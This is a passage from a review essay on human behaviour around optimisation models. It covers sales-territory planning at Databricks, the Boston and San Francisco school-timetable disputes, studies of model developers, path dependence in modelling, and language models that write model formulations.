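Suppose a leader moves a hospital's account from Lee to Kim, who knows the hospital's buyers, and this lowers the rest of the plan's score by 4 points. Without the third term, the next run would give the account back to Lee to regain the 4 points, and the leader would have to repeat the edit. If the third term adds 6 points for keeping the edit, the account stays with Kim and the software rearranges the other accounts around that choice. If later changes increase the loss from 4 points to 9, the software proposes Lee again.

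The weight γ therefore determines how strongly the software preserves edits. At zero it undoes every edit that worsens the model's objective, and at a very high value it keeps every edit. Field leaders still make the final decision, because the software only produces scenarios that they can adopt, adjust or ignore. Like the hydropower proposal to change a model's inputs, this method saves people from working out all the knock-on effects of a change. But it doesn't require them to give a reason, so an edit that protects a friend's commission gets the same weight as one based on knowledge of the customer.

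Databricks also tested a common objection, that changing a customer's salesperson does harm. Planners had long believed this but had no measure of how much. Wang and Turiel compared accounts that changed hands with similar accounts that did not, and found that those that changed hands used less of the company's product over the following year. The estimated drop was about three times as large for fast-growing accounts as for established ones. The company did not reassign accounts at random, so some may have changed hands because they were already in trouble. Once the model included continuity, planners could see how many accounts they would have to reassign to distribute opportunities more fairly. The table shows plans from a test on historical data.

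| Emphasis of the plan | Imbalance between salespeople removed | Accounts reassigned, compared with the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly on continuity | 34% | 46% fewer |
| Mildly on continuity | 71% | 10% fewer |
| Chosen plan | 94% | – |
| Mildly on balance | 95% | 10% more |
| Strongly on balance | 95% | 19% more |

Going further than the chosen plan would break many more relationships and barely improve balance. A leader who disagrees can name the row they prefer, which is more useful than a general complaint about the software.

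Wang and Turiel also measured how well plans complied with the company's rules, such as limits on each salesperson's workload. In the historical test, the optimiser's plan improved compliance by 78% over the experts' plan. In actual use, after the leaders' edits, compliance improved by only 17% over the previous plan, and opportunities were 7% more evenly balanced. Wang and Turiel attribute the gap to experts trading some compliance for local judgement. That may be right, but they acknowledge that rules, accounts and behaviour can change between planning rounds. They also don't report how many edits the leaders made or whether the edited accounts went on to buy more, so the edits could reflect good judgement or bad habits. They propose testing the system by introducing it in some districts before others, in stages or at random.

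### School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

Field leaders at Databricks could edit the plan before it took effect. In Boston, parents objected to a plan they saw only after officials had chosen it.

Many school districts stagger their start times so that they can reuse buses. Three schools that start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 can share one bus, but they would need three if they all started at 8:30. In *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe models they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Boston's public schools, one to design the bus routes and another to choose the start times.

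Boston's school district adopted the optimised bus routes in 2017. It ran 50 fewer buses, saved about $5 million a year and kept the same quality of service. The change hardly affected families' daily routines, so they had little reason to object.

Medical research suggests that teenagers do better when school starts later, and in December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform prioritising later starts for older students and earlier finishes for young children. The district then published a timetable that would have changed the hours of about 85% of its schools, with some elementary schools running from 7:15 to 1:15. Parents protested that they would have to pay for afternoon childcare or change their working hours, that young children would have to get up too early, and that the district had not consulted them properly. The superintendent withdrew the timetable before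 the end of the month.

The conflict came from the trade-off between schools, not from the algorithm. If a district moves its high schools out of the 7:30 slot without buying more buses, other schools must move into it. The committee had approved aims that nobody strongly disliked, before families could see which schools would be worse off. People may agree that teenagers should sleep longer without agreeing that their own six-year-old should start at 7:15, so approval of an objective is a weak basis for imposing the plan that maximises it.

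A parent who has taken a job that ends at three faces a real problem when school ends at 1:15, even if the new timetable would have suited the family better had it always been in place. The protests therefore should not be put down to status quo bias alone. The model had no data on thousands of families' jobs and childcare, so the parents, like the printer manager, had private information. Unlike a warehouse manager, they could not override the plan themselves, but they could put pressure on the mayor, who appointed the committee and needed their votes.

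*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes Delarue and Martin's later work with Zhen Lian on school hours in San Francisco. The researchers used software to produce many schedules rather than look for a single best one. Officials examined the schedules and said what was wrong, and the researchers used their objections to generate more. This helps when officials can't state all their priorities in advance. An official may not think to ask that two neighbouring schools finish at similar times until they see a schedule that makes parents with a child at each wait two hours. San Francisco introduced new hours in August 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport.

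San Francisco's circumstances also differed, so the process may not explain all of the difference. A new California law was about to require most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30, so officials could not keep the old timetable. The change also took effect as schools returned to full-time classroom teaching after the pandemic closures, when many families' routines had already broken down. In both cities, the researchers dealt mainly with officials. Exploring many schedules can help officials understand their own priorities, but unless they already know what parents want, they still have to ask.

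### What a single case can establish

A case can show that something happens and how it happened, which is enough to refute a general claim. Managers at the pharmaceutical company valued accuracy, knew some statistics and complained about the workload, yet they kept overriding the software for years when the overrides didn't help. This refutes the expectation that such managers would stop. In Boston, the public did not accept a plan whose aims had won a unanimous vote, so such a vote does not ensure public acceptance.

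Case studies are also good at revealing people's reasons. Fildes and Goodwin argue that a postal questionnaire would not have uncovered how managers thought about the system. They and their colleagues interviewed seven people in different jobs, watched two forecasting meetings, took separate notes, asked the company to correct their account, and checked what people said against the forecasts. The last step was essential because the managers had wrongly described how they used the system. The Amazon reports rely on documents and messages that someone chose to pass to a journalist, and on a reply from a company protecting its reputation. Outsiders can't check either against the warehouses' results.

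No single case shows how common a problem is. Journalists have little reason to report on a warehouse where managers follow the software, and a school district that changes its hours without protest gets less attention than Boston did. The forecasting case can be compared with other evidence, because Fildes and Goodwin had seen similar behaviour in several companies, and their earlier survey found that forecasters changed two-thirds of statistical forecasts or averaged them with their own. There is no comparable survey of warehouse managers, so the Amazon case can't show whether most of them would resist staffing software or only those whose complaints reached the press.

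## Studies of the people who develop optimisation models

Several of the overrides and protests described so far began with something a model left out. Boston's timetable model had no data on parents' working hours, and the supermarkets' software did not include the cost of filling shelves on a busy Friday. Developers decide what a model contains. Researchers have interviewed a few developers, recorded others at work, and examined how the order of a developer's choices can change the answer.

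### Fifteen developers describe their projects

The most detailed recent account is the interview study by Lawless and colleagues, which is also the source of the printer factory example. They interviewed 15 model developers in the United States for an average of about 44 minutes each. Every participant had completed at least one real optimisation project, in fields such as healthcare, defence, farming and logistics. Each described one or two projects from the first conversation to the final product, drew a diagram of the steps and pointed out where the work had got stuck. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into 17 themes.

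They divided the work into six stages, shown here with the printer factory as an illustration.

| Stage | What the developer does | In the printer factory |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting the problem | Finds out what the client wants to decide | The factory wants the most profitable daily mix |
| Data processing | Obtains and cleans the numbers | Profit per printer, capacity of each team |
| Formulation | Writes the objective and constraints | Maximise 200*c* + 70*b*, within three limits |
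| Implementation | Codes the model for a solver | A short program |
| Validation | Checks that the plan makes sense | Shows "20 and 15" to the manager |
| Deployment | Hands over the plan or the software | The recommendation appears every morning |

Real projects rarely followed this order from top to bottom. Developers returned to earlier stages when a client changed the requirements or when the data lacked what the model needed.

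### What clients mention only after seeing a plan

Clients' first requests were usually vague and sometimes contradictory. A developer in defence described clients who wanted one thing to go up or another to go down, which was never specific enough to model. The knowledge developers needed was also spread across business leaders, engineers and the eventual users, and the people with hands-on experience could be the hardest to reach. A consultant said that some clients who ask for optimisation only need to change a business process.

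Many constraints surfaced only when the developer showed the client a solution. A transport analyst said that "99% of the time" the client found something missing and would then object, citing a rule nobody had mentioned. That figure is one person's estimate or exaggeration, but other developers also used draft solutions to draw out criticism.

One weakness of the method is that a draft plan reveals only the constraints it breaks. Suppose the printer factory has two limits that the developer doesn't know about. Customers will take only 18 colour printers, and the storeroom can hold only 16 black-and-white ones. The developer's first plan is for 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers, and the sales office objects to the 20. The storeroom manager has no reason to object, since 15 will fit. The developer adds the sales limit and returns with a plan for 18 and 17, and the storeroom manager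 then objects to the 17. The third plan, 18 and 16, satisfies everybody.

If the sales limit had been 19 on the day of the meeting, the second plan would have been 19 and 16, and the developer would not have learned of the storeroom limit until months later, when sales weakened and the manager overrode a plan that called for more stock than the storeroom could hold. Some overrides therefore give the developer information that the interviews missed, and a company that records the reasons for them, as the hydropower producer did, can use those reasons to complete the model.

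### Data, quick checks and plans that are good enough

Two of the developers estimated that they spent about 70% of their time cleaning data, and another estimated that 70% of the lines in their code dealt with data. These figures are recollections, but the developers broadly agreed that data were a major bottleneck. Clients kept records in several old systems with little documentation, and permission to use the data could take a long time to get.

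The available data also affected how developers defined the problem. Several developers wanted to understand the data before writing a model, since the records may determine, for example, whether the model can plan by the day or only by the month. Models that allow for uncertainty need probabilities, which clients often don't have, so developers simplify the model or ask experts for estimates. In the printer factory, a developer who can't find out how likely weak colour sales are may treat 20 sales as certain. The manager who later makes 18 might be reacting to a risk that the developer knew about but couldn't quantify.

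Developers commonly checked a model with what Lawless and colleagues call "sniff tests", judging whether the output looked plausible. One spotted impossible pick-up and drop-off times this way. Some added constraints one at a time and checked whether the solution changed as expected. A few used more formal methods, including the consultant, who had a separate program to check solutions and another to flag data that broke the model's assumptions.

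A sniff test catches absurd plans well but is less useful for telling a good plan from a mediocre one, as Liu and colleagues found with people who could only look at the routes. It may also bias people against a good plan that looks odd. The workshop owner who had always ordered parts on Monday would probably reject a plan that skipped the Monday order, even if the van was certain to go on Tuesday.

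Developers also deliberately settled for less than the best plan. They agreed a time limit with the client, such as 15 minutes for a monthly plan, and didn't try to speed the model up once it met the limit. One developer's first version ran for more than 24 hours, so the team split the problem into smaller stages and added heuristics, quick methods that look for a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. Another rebuilt a healthcare model in Excel because the client's staff didn't use specialist software, and accepted a rougher answer from Excel's weaker solver.

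A solver may stop at a plan that is good enough but not optimal, which affects how researchers should score overrides. An override that beats the recommendation on the model's own objective is a sign that the solver stopped too soon. For example, if the printer software stopped early at 19 colour and 16 black-and-white printers, a manager who changed the plan to 20 and 15 would gain $130 without any private information.

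### Who was in the sample

Six of the 15 developers were PhD students, who may have worked on smaller projects than full-time professionals, or with clients who had less at stake. Lawless and colleagues did not compare the students with the other developers. The average experience was ten years, but nine participants had five years or less, so a few veterans raised the average. The researchers recruited six participants through personal connections and three more through other participants, and people who know one another may share habits.

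They also interviewed no clients or managers. A developer may correctly remember that the client forgot to mention a constraint, but the client might remember that the developer never asked. The study doesn't connect what developers did with what happened afterwards, so it can't show, for example, whether models that went through more rounds of criticism had fewer overrides. A company with many models could examine this by recording how many users saw a draft plan before each release and comparing override rates in the following months.

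### Earlier interviews in Britain

Lawless and colleagues knew of no earlier study of optimisation model developers, but researchers had studied people who build operational research models more generally. Jones's (1993) doctoral thesis, *A critique of the practice and methodology of operational research*, reports in-depth interviews with a small sample of British practitioners, most of whom were in-house consultants. When Jones asked one of them what operational research was, the practitioner answered that it was whatever operational research people do, then admitted that much of their own work wasn't really operational research.

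Jones concluded that practitioners spent less time solving problems than helping clients deal with them, and that a model could be as much a way of talking to a client as a source of answers. The techniques practitioners used differed markedly from those in textbooks and university courses. More than 30 years later, developers told Lawless and colleagues that courses also differed from practice in supplying clean data, which real clients do not.

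### Twelve experts thinking aloud

Interviews depend on memory, and people may describe how they think they ought to work. Willemain, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, used both interviews and direct observation. In *Insights on Modeling from a Dozen Experts* (Willemain, 1994), twelve expert modellers described themselves, their models and the clients they liked to work for. In *Model Formulation* (Willemain, 1995), twelve experts thought aloud while working on hour-long exercises.

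Waisel, Wallace and Willemain explain in *Using Diagrammatic Representations in Mathematical Modeling* that the four exercises varied in how complicated the situation was and how clear the client's goal was.

| | Clear goal | Vague goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple situation | How many draft television commercials to make before paying to broadcast the final one | How to automate university admissions and judge the result |
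| Complex situation | How much a university's alumni will donate in each of the next five years | How many trees the world should plant and harvest each year |

Four of the experts worked on all four exercises, and the other eight did one each. Willemain then coded the transcripts by topic:

- context, meaning the client's problem
- structure, meaning the form of the model
- realisation, meaning how to turn that form into a working model
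- assessment, meaning whether the model is any good
- implementation, meaning how the client will use it

On average the experts moved through the topics in that order, but they switched often, usually between structure and another topic, most commonly assessment. They proposed a piece of structure, asked whether it worked, and changed it, rather than writing a whole model and then validating it, as a diagram of stages would suggest. Another study of experts who thought aloud, *Role of Control in the Model Formulation Process*, likewise found that its experts followed no approach fixed in advance.

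The experts' drawings show one of these checks in progress. In the admissions exercise, one expert sketched a list of applicants in order of merit, asked how far down the list the university should go, and then drew a second sketch with a cut-off. Waisel and colleagues interpret this as the expert comparing the first sketch with a mental picture of the admissions process and finding that it lacked a cut-off. Sketches accompanied about 39% of the lines in the transcripts, ranging from 34% for the commercials exercise, which was arguably the easiest, to 45% for the trees exercise.

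Willemain's experts had no client to talk to, so the transcripts could not include the conversations that developers in Lawless and colleagues' study considered essential. An expert working alone can notice that a drawing has no cut-off, but cannot find out that the sales office expects weak demand. The exercises were also too short to include the months of waiting for data.

Tako and Robinson, in *Model development in discrete-event simulation and system dynamics*, list similar drawbacks of the method, including the risk that people behave differently when observed. They still preferred it to interviews, which might not reflect what modellers actually do. Ten experts built a simulation of the British prison population. Five used discrete-event simulation, which follows individual prisoners through the system, and five used system dynamics, which tracks total numbers and the flows between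 them. Both groups switched topics about 500 times in all. The discrete-event group concentrated more on coding and testing the model, and the system dynamics group on deciding what it should contain.

The two groups had the same written case, and their basic models gave nearly the same numbers. But as well as forecasting the number of prisoners, the system dynamics modellers tended to consider wider aims, such as reducing crime or the cost of prisons to society. They also added more structure for trying out different policies. With only five people in each group, personal backgrounds could explain some of this. These were simulations, not optimisation models, but if a modeller's usual method affects which aims they consider, a client who hires a different specialist to build an optimisation model may get a different objective.

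### How the order of choices changes the recommendation

Hämäläinen and Lahtinen (2016), in *Path dependence in Operational Research*, call this kind of effect path dependence, meaning that a project's result depends on the route the modellers took. Their examples of steps include choosing the team, framing the problem, selecting a type of model, collecting data and deciding the order in which to specify and solve the parts. They identify seven possible causes, among them learning, people's motives, uncertainty and the procedure itself.

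The printer factory illustrates the last of these steps. Suppose a developer splits the problem in two, as developers do when a model runs too slowly. The black-and-white team starts earlier in the day, so the developer plans its work first and gives the colour team whatever capacity remains on the tray machine. The first stage sets black-and-white production at 30 printers, the most the team can make. That leaves capacity for five colour printers, for a profit of 30 × $70 plus 5 × $200, or $3,100. If the developer plans the colour printers first, the result is 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers, for a profit of $5,050. Both versions have the same data, constraints and profit figures, and each stage is optimal given the one before it.

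Solving both parts together removes this problem, but it is harder to remove when the route affects what people tell the developer. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen tested such a case with Even Swaps, a method for choosing between options that differ in several ways. The decision-maker repeatedly changes one feature of an option and names the change in another feature that would exactly make up for it. Once the options are equal on one feature, the decision-maker can ignore that feature.

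Suppose supplier A charges €10,000 and delivers in six days, while supplier B charges €11,000 and delivers in four. A buyer who values the two days saved at exactly €1,000 should be indifferent. But people tend to give extra weight to whichever feature they use to state their answer, a bias called scale compatibility.

- Asked how much more A could charge if it delivered in four days, the buyer thinks in euros, gives them too much weight and answers €800. A now costs €10,800 for delivery in four days, so it beats B.
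- Asked how much faster A must be if it charged €11,000, the buyer thinks in days, gives those too much weight and answers 1.6 days. A now takes 4.4 days at the same price as B, so B wins.

Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) report an experiment in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* in which different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. The researchers attribute this to small biases that build up from one swap to the next and arise partly from scale compatibility and partly from the extra weight people give to losses.

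Model developers face a similar problem when they ask a client how much weight each goal should have in an objective. In a talk also called *Path Dependence in Operational Research*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) imagine a client who cares equally about three goals but doubles the weight of whichever goal serves as the measuring stick in a comparison. Suppose the goals are cost, punctuality and workload. If the developer compares cost with punctuality and then punctuality with workload, using the first goal in each pair as the measuring stick, the weights come out as 4:2:1. If the developer works in the reverse order, starting from workload, the weights come out as 1:2:4.

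Suppose the model has to choose between two plans. Plan A scores 9 for cost and 4 for each of the other goals, while plan B scores 5 for cost and 7 for each of the others.

| Comparisons | Weights (cost : punctuality : workload) | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from cost | 4 : 2 : 1 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Starting from workload | 1 : 2 : 4 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Full circle | 1 : 1 : 1 | 5.7 | 6.3 |

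The developer who starts from cost recommends plan A, although the client would prefer plan B. The last row adds a comparison of workload with cost. The client's answers now imply that cost matters twice as much as punctuality, punctuality twice as much as workload, and workload twice as much as cost. No set of weights fits all three answers. The best compromise is equal weights, which match the client's true preferences. The errors cancel because they are the same size in every comparison. If the client exaggerated the importance of cost more than that of the other goals, the extra comparison would reduce the error without removing it.

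### Why modellers stay on a poor path

Modellers may not notice that they have taken a poor route. Lahtinen, Guillaume and Hämäläinen (2017), in *The path perspective on modelling projects*, describe teams that become anchored to their first approach and only refine it, or look for evidence that supports what they already believed. In Willemain's transcripts, one expert working on the commercials exercise sketched a comparison of budget with effectiveness, which reminded them of the analytic hierarchy process. The expert then used the next drawings to develop that technique, which turns comparisons between pairs of options into scores. A different first sketch might have brought a different technique to mind.

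Lahtinen and colleagues advise teams to set explicit criteria for success and to reserve resources for changing direction or starting again. For important problems, they suggest running two independent projects in parallel, which would roughly double the modelling cost. A city might accept that cost before changing the hours of most of its schools, but a shop would not accept it for setting each week's prices. These recommendations have not been tested. Two teams could also reach the same answer because both had made the same conventional choice.

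Conventional modelling choices can skew results. Dwyer, Holt and Lester (2025), in *Ensuring model assumptions support effective decision making*, studied ecological models of the Murray–Darling Basin, a river system in south-eastern Australia where managers use thousands of flow targets to guide water allocation. With the same climate and management, changing assumptions such as how the model groups information and which periods it covers could move the share of water targets met from about 30% to about 80%. Simple or default choices could give the more optimistic results, and the differences were especially noticeable in dry periods.

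The way a modeller groups targets can change the reported success rate. In an invented case, ten wetlands have five targets each, and the river meets 40 of the 50, or 80%. If the ten failures are spread over seven wetlands, only three wetlands meet all their targets. A modeller who counts a wetland as a success only when it meets every target would then report 30%.

These models predict what will happen to the river and do not determine how the water is shared. But an optimisation model could use such a prediction in a constraint, for example that at least half of the targets must be met. The same plan would then be acceptable under one way of counting and forbidden under the other, and the water manager who received the recommendation might never learn that someone had chosen between the two. Dwyer and colleagues advise comparing several models instead of blending them, and testing predictions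 against real data.

### Language models that write the formulation

Some researchers want software to take over much of the developer's work. Their systems use a large language model to read a problem description in ordinary language, write the objective and constraints, and pass them to a solver. Lawless and Udell, two of the interviewers, helped build one called OptiMUS. In their interview study, Lawless and colleagues observe that most such systems are for people without expertise in optimisation, and aim to bypass experts rather than help them.

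The study gives no accuracy figures for these systems, and any from 2025 would be out of date because language models have improved quickly. Even a system that translated every description perfectly would miss any constraint the client left out. If the client doesn't mention that customers will buy only 18 colour printers, the system's model still recommends 20. Accuracy on complete, textbook-style problems therefore overstates how often a system would produce the right model for a real client, whose first request is usually vague. The software could still shorten the rounds of objections and revisions by producing a new plan as soon as the client names a missing constraint. Lawless and colleagues suggest using it to offer clients several concrete versions of a vague goal to choose from.

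Testing the translation is also hard. Suppose a language model reads the description of the printer factory and leaves out the limit of 30 black-and-white printers. The solver still returns 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers with a profit of $5,050, because that plan is well below the limit. A test that compared only the profit with the known answer would pass the formulation, and a manager checking whether the plan looked sensible would accept it too. The error appears on the first day the colour team is off work, when the software recommends 35 black-and-white printers and the factory can make only 30.

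The consultant in the interview study worried that people without training would get a wrong answer and not know it. All the participants were experts, so the study can't show how often that happens. In Chen and colleagues' study, people judged a language model's robot plans correctly 76% of the time. That figure may overstate how well people can check a formulation, because a reader can trace a robot's steps from room to room, but nothing on the page shows that a constraint is missing.

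In *Teaching Novices to Model* (OR/MS Today, 2006), Willemain and Powell report that novices often settle too early on one approach and follow it uncritically, whereas experts consider several and keep checking their own progress. A language model can supply the formulation, but the user still has to assess it, and these findings suggest that novices are likely to do this poorly.

Training might help, although there is little evidence. Powell compared students on a modelling course with a control group, before and after the course. *How novices formulate models. Part II* (2007) reports indications that the course made novices behave more like experts, but the earlier summary described the study as a small pilot that showed no dramatic improvement.

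In a direct test, researchers would give managers a problem description and a formulation written by a language model, with a constraint missing or wrong in half of the cases. They would record which plans the managers carried out and whether the managers found the errors. Some participants could also see each constraint translated into a sentence, such as "the colour team makes at most 20 printers a day". Lawless and colleagues point out that people can check the constraints of an optimisation model more easily than the workings of a machine-learning system. Comparing the two groups would show whether the sentences extend this advantage to managers who can't read the mathematics, and whether those managers notice when a constraint has been left out.

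## Why model developers have been studied less

Lawless and colleagues knew of no earlier study of people who develop optimisation models. Whether one finds any depends on where one looks and whom one counts as a developer.

### Counting the studies

The 2021 review by Franco and colleagues gives a rough count of studies on how people behave when they use operational research methods on a set task or a real problem. They searched six journals for the years 1989 to 2018: *Decision Support Systems*, the *European Journal of Operational Research*, the *Journal of the Operational Research Society*, *Management Science*, *Omega* and *Operations Research*. Their keyword searches returned 4,677 papers, of which 36 qualified. They found another 43 by following citations to and from papers they already had, for a total of 79.

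They sorted the 79 papers by two features. The first is whether the researchers assume that outside causes and fixed traits determine what people do, or that people choose how to use a method and may adapt it. The second is whether the researchers measure variables, as in an experiment, or trace a sequence of events, as in a study of recorded meetings. The table shows how many papers are of each type.

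| | Causes determine behaviour | People choose how to use the method |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers measure variables | 54 | 2 |
| Researchers trace events | 12 | 11 |

An experiment in which some managers see the printer factory's plan as a chart and others see it as numbers would be among the 54. A study using film of planning meetings to see how a manager adapts the software to their own purposes would be among the 11.

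The review also groups the findings into eight themes. Four come from studies that measure variables: reactions to different ways of setting up a method, individual differences, the effects of model-based support, and uses the designers did not intend. The other four come from studies that trace events: how people build models, how groups work through a problem, how facilitators run modelling workshops, and how people, software and other materials affect one another during a project.

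Franco and colleagues list seven of the 79 papers (9%) under model building, and none of the seven is specifically about people who develop optimisation models. Two use the recordings of Willemain's twelve experts thinking aloud, two study MBA students, and three study simulation specialists. Some of the twelve experts may well have built optimisation models in their jobs, and the exercise about television commercials lends itself to an optimisation model, but Willemain was studying modelling in general.

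These papers also cover fewer modellers than the number of papers suggests, because researchers reuse their recordings. McHaney, Tako and Robinson (2014), in *Model Building in System Dynamics and Discrete-Event Simulation*, analysed the language of ten simulation experts, apparently the same ten whom Tako and Robinson had recorded.

By contrast, the review lists 13 papers on how people answer questions about the importance of different goals. This is upstream work, because the answers become weights in an objective. But the participants play the client, and the researchers vary the questioning procedure without studying the developers who would use it. So the journals the review covers have published more on the upstream stage than on the developers who work in it.

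### Research outside the count

The review leaves some relevant work out. It does not cover information systems journals other than *Decision Support Systems*, and it excludes applications whose findings rest only on anecdotes or people's own reports. Several studies of optimisation formulation lie outside the six journals:

- Orlikowski and Dhar (1986), in *Imposing Structure on Linear Programming Problems*, collected 25 transcripts of experts and novices turning problem descriptions into optimisation models. They described a range of knowledge from experts with a specialised vocabulary down to novices who might know only school algebra.
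- *MODFORM* reports a study of experienced modellers thinking aloud, which uses production planning, the printer factory's problem, as its illustration. The modellers linked particular features of a problem to parts of the mathematics and used these links again when revising the model, but seldom put them into words.
- *Role of Control in the Model Formulation Process*, another study of experts at work, appeared in the journal *Information Systems Research*.

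*Operations Research* published two more papers on linear programming, the branch of optimisation in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums, as in the printer factory. *Understanding Linear Programming Modeling Through an Examination of the Early Papers* uses the field's first decade of publications to work out how experts organise their thinking. *Using Analogical Reasoning and Schema Formation to Improve the Success* compares ways of teaching formulation and reports that students do better if they learn a conceptual framework before seeing examples.

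Lawless and colleagues' statement is therefore too strong if it covers formulation, which researchers were already studying in the 1980s. It is more accurate for whole projects, in which a developer has to find the problem, obtain the data, persuade the client and hand over the software.

Researchers on problem structuring could object more broadly. Their methods help a group agree on what its problem is, often by drawing diagrams together, and these researchers have long treated the early stages of a project as the important ones. Recent studies in the field observe the work directly. Velez-Castiblanco and colleagues (2016) recorded a workshop in which a team designed a real project, and traced how the team's discussion of what to include shaped the design. Tavella and Papadopoulos (2015) compared expert and novice facilitators and found that the experts moved mainly between building the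 model and assessing it, much as Willemain's experts did.

As the objection says, researchers have studied the upstream stage, but the recordings are fairly recent. Eight of the review's eleven papers that trace events and treat people as free to adapt the method date from the 2010s. In a draft of their 2013 paper, Hämäläinen and colleagues complained that problem structuring had remained mainly theoretical and lacked real behavioural studies. A facilitator's job also differs from a developer's. A group that draws a diagram together can see everything in it, whereas the printer manager receives "20 and 15" without seeing which limits the developer included. The main lesson for optimisation may be the practical one that clients will sometimes let a researcher record the meetings in which a model takes shape.

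There are few studies of optimisation developers at work, although by 2015 modellers in general had been studied more than other people involved in projects. That year, Franco and Hämäläinen cited several studies of expert and novice modellers and said there was still little work on how others, such as clients and sponsors, shape a project.

### Whether the profession's priorities explain it

Researchers most often say that model developers have been studied less because the discipline values new techniques. Lawless and colleagues say that academics in optimisation traditionally prize advances in modelling and algorithms over the human side of practice. Willemain made the same complaint in 1995, and *Conceptual modelling and the project process in real simulation projects*, a survey of 102 simulation modellers, reports that very little work had followed many years later. Ackermann and Howick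 (2021), in *Experiences of mixed method OR Practitioners*, found that most research on projects combining several methods also gave technical descriptions of the models instead of describing how they were built.

When Willemain asked experts to list the qualities of an effective modeller, 43% of their answers concerned mindset, such as creativity, and 26% concerned non-technical skills, such as communication.

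However, a preference for technique should have held back research on decision-makers as well as on model developers. It can explain why only 79 papers qualified, but not why so few of them are about model building. Franco and Hämäläinen explain the late arrival of behavioural research in general by suggesting that a discipline turns to behaviour once its theory has matured, but this explanation has the same limitation.

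Model developers may have been studied less because fewer researchers were equipped to study them. This is an inference, but it fits the sources of the evidence on how people use model outputs. Psychologists and economists already wanted to know how people take advice, learn from feedback and cope with risk, and they could study all three through forecasting or inventory tasks without knowing how to write an optimisation model. Someone studying developers has to be able to read a formulation, and most people who can do so work in a discipline that rewards other kinds of research.

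### The missing yardstick

Downstream researchers can usually compare a decision with the best one. Franco and colleagues list comparison with a known or optimal solution among the usual measures in studies of variables. A model formulation has no such reference point. In *Behavioural issues in environmental modelling*, Hämäläinen stresses that no single valid model fits every purpose, because the right level of detail depends on what the model is for. If one developer plans the printer factory by the day and another by the week, a researcher cannot score either choice as an error.

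Model developers may have been studied less than decision-makers partly because successful modelling is hard to measure. O'Keefe (2016), in *Experimental behavioural research in operational research*, calls the experimental work on how modellers behave "long standing, but thin" and discusses the "problem of the dependent variable", meaning the question of which benefits an experiment can measure. A grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, describes a project on model formulation that aimed, among other things, to develop ways to judge whether a formulation is successful. Neither source gives this difficulty as the reason developers have received less attention, so the explanation is an inference.

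One plausible explanation is that model developers' work often has no clear standard to judge it against, and researchers have run experiments where such a standard exists. Textbook problems have correct formulations, and students can attempt dozens of them, so researchers can easily compare teaching methods. But these problems leave out the work of discovering constraints.

A researcher could put that part back into an experiment. For example, 40 developers could each interview an actor playing the printer factory's production manager. The actor would know about five limits, mention two at the start, and reveal the other three only when asked a suitable question or shown a plan that breaks them. The researcher could count how many limits each model includes, and test whether developers who show an early draft find more than those who spend the same time asking questions. The number of limits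 found is an incomplete measure of a good model, but no cruder than adherence as a measure of a good decision.

The lack of a standard for scoring models also doesn't explain the shortage of interviews and observations, which don't need one. Lawless and colleagues learned a good deal without scoring any models.

### Records, access and cost

Another explanation, also inferred rather than stated, is that overrides leave better records than formulations do. If the printer factory works 250 days a year, its software stores 250 recommendations and 250 decisions, and Zara's records contained more than 370,000. That year the factory may have only one formulation, by one developer. Earlier versions of the model and the emails that led to them might survive, but a researcher would have to read them one at a time and could not easily separate the developer's habits from the peculiarities of the factory.

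Developers may also be few, expensive to recruit and unable to talk about clients' business. No source in this literature counts them or blames confidentiality for the gap, but some recruitment figures support the first two points. Lawless and colleagues found only two of their participants by advertising on professional networks and social media, and four through a talk at a conference. The simulation survey approached its modellers in 2006 with these results:

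| Where the researchers looked | People approached | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation workshop in Britain | 60 | 30 |
| Software users' conference | 68 | 10 |
| Authors of papers at a US conference, by email | about 600 | 62 |

Meeting people at a specialist event worked far better than emailing them. The table also shows that a small team could collect information on 102 real projects in seven weeks. Most respondents had later changed their first model design, usually by making it more complicated, and coding took about twice as long as any other activity. The same questionnaire would be feasible in optimisation, which also has conferences and software users. Time and expense are therefore a weak explanation for the lack of a survey, though they can explain why nobody has recorded 200 developers at work.

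### Researchers who build models themselves

Many of the people who could study developers are developers themselves. They may feel they already know how modelling works, and they may not want to report colleagues' mistakes. Hämäläinen comes close to saying this when he writes that guidance on best practice in modelling seems to assume well-meaning users who can avoid psychological biases in their own work, and that nobody has compared how well different modellers follow it. Guidance on ethics has the same gap. It offers many principles, but there are few retrospective analyses of real cases and no experiments on whether people follow the principles.

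He also lists biases that probably affect modellers but that researchers have rarely studied in them. A developer who knows one technique may see every problem as suitable for it. Another may keep repairing an unsuitable model because abandoning it would mean admitting that months of work were wasted. An employer could look for the second bias by checking whether teams that have spent more on a model are slower to replace it after a failed test.

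However, being a developer also helps a researcher study developers. Lawless and Udell build optimisation software and recruited partly through people they knew, and Hämäläinen writes "we modellers" in a paper that criticises modellers. Insiders have produced much of the existing evidence. Their influence is clearer in the literature's content, which includes a lot of advice on how to model and little data on how people do it.

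### The comparison with machine learning

Researchers have studied people who build machine-learning systems in large numbers, even though they too are busy, well paid and bound by confidentiality, and their projects also start with vague requests. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, found 50 studies up to 2022 that had interviewed or surveyed practitioners across several projects. The 43 that gave figures reported 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, although some people may have taken part more than once. The full literature is larger, because the meta-summary excluded studies concerned only with data scientists' modelling work.

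The individual studies were not huge. At most 39 of the 50 involved interviews, so the average was roughly 24 interviews or slightly more, compared with 15 for Lawless and colleagues. The difference is that dozens of teams decided to do such a study.

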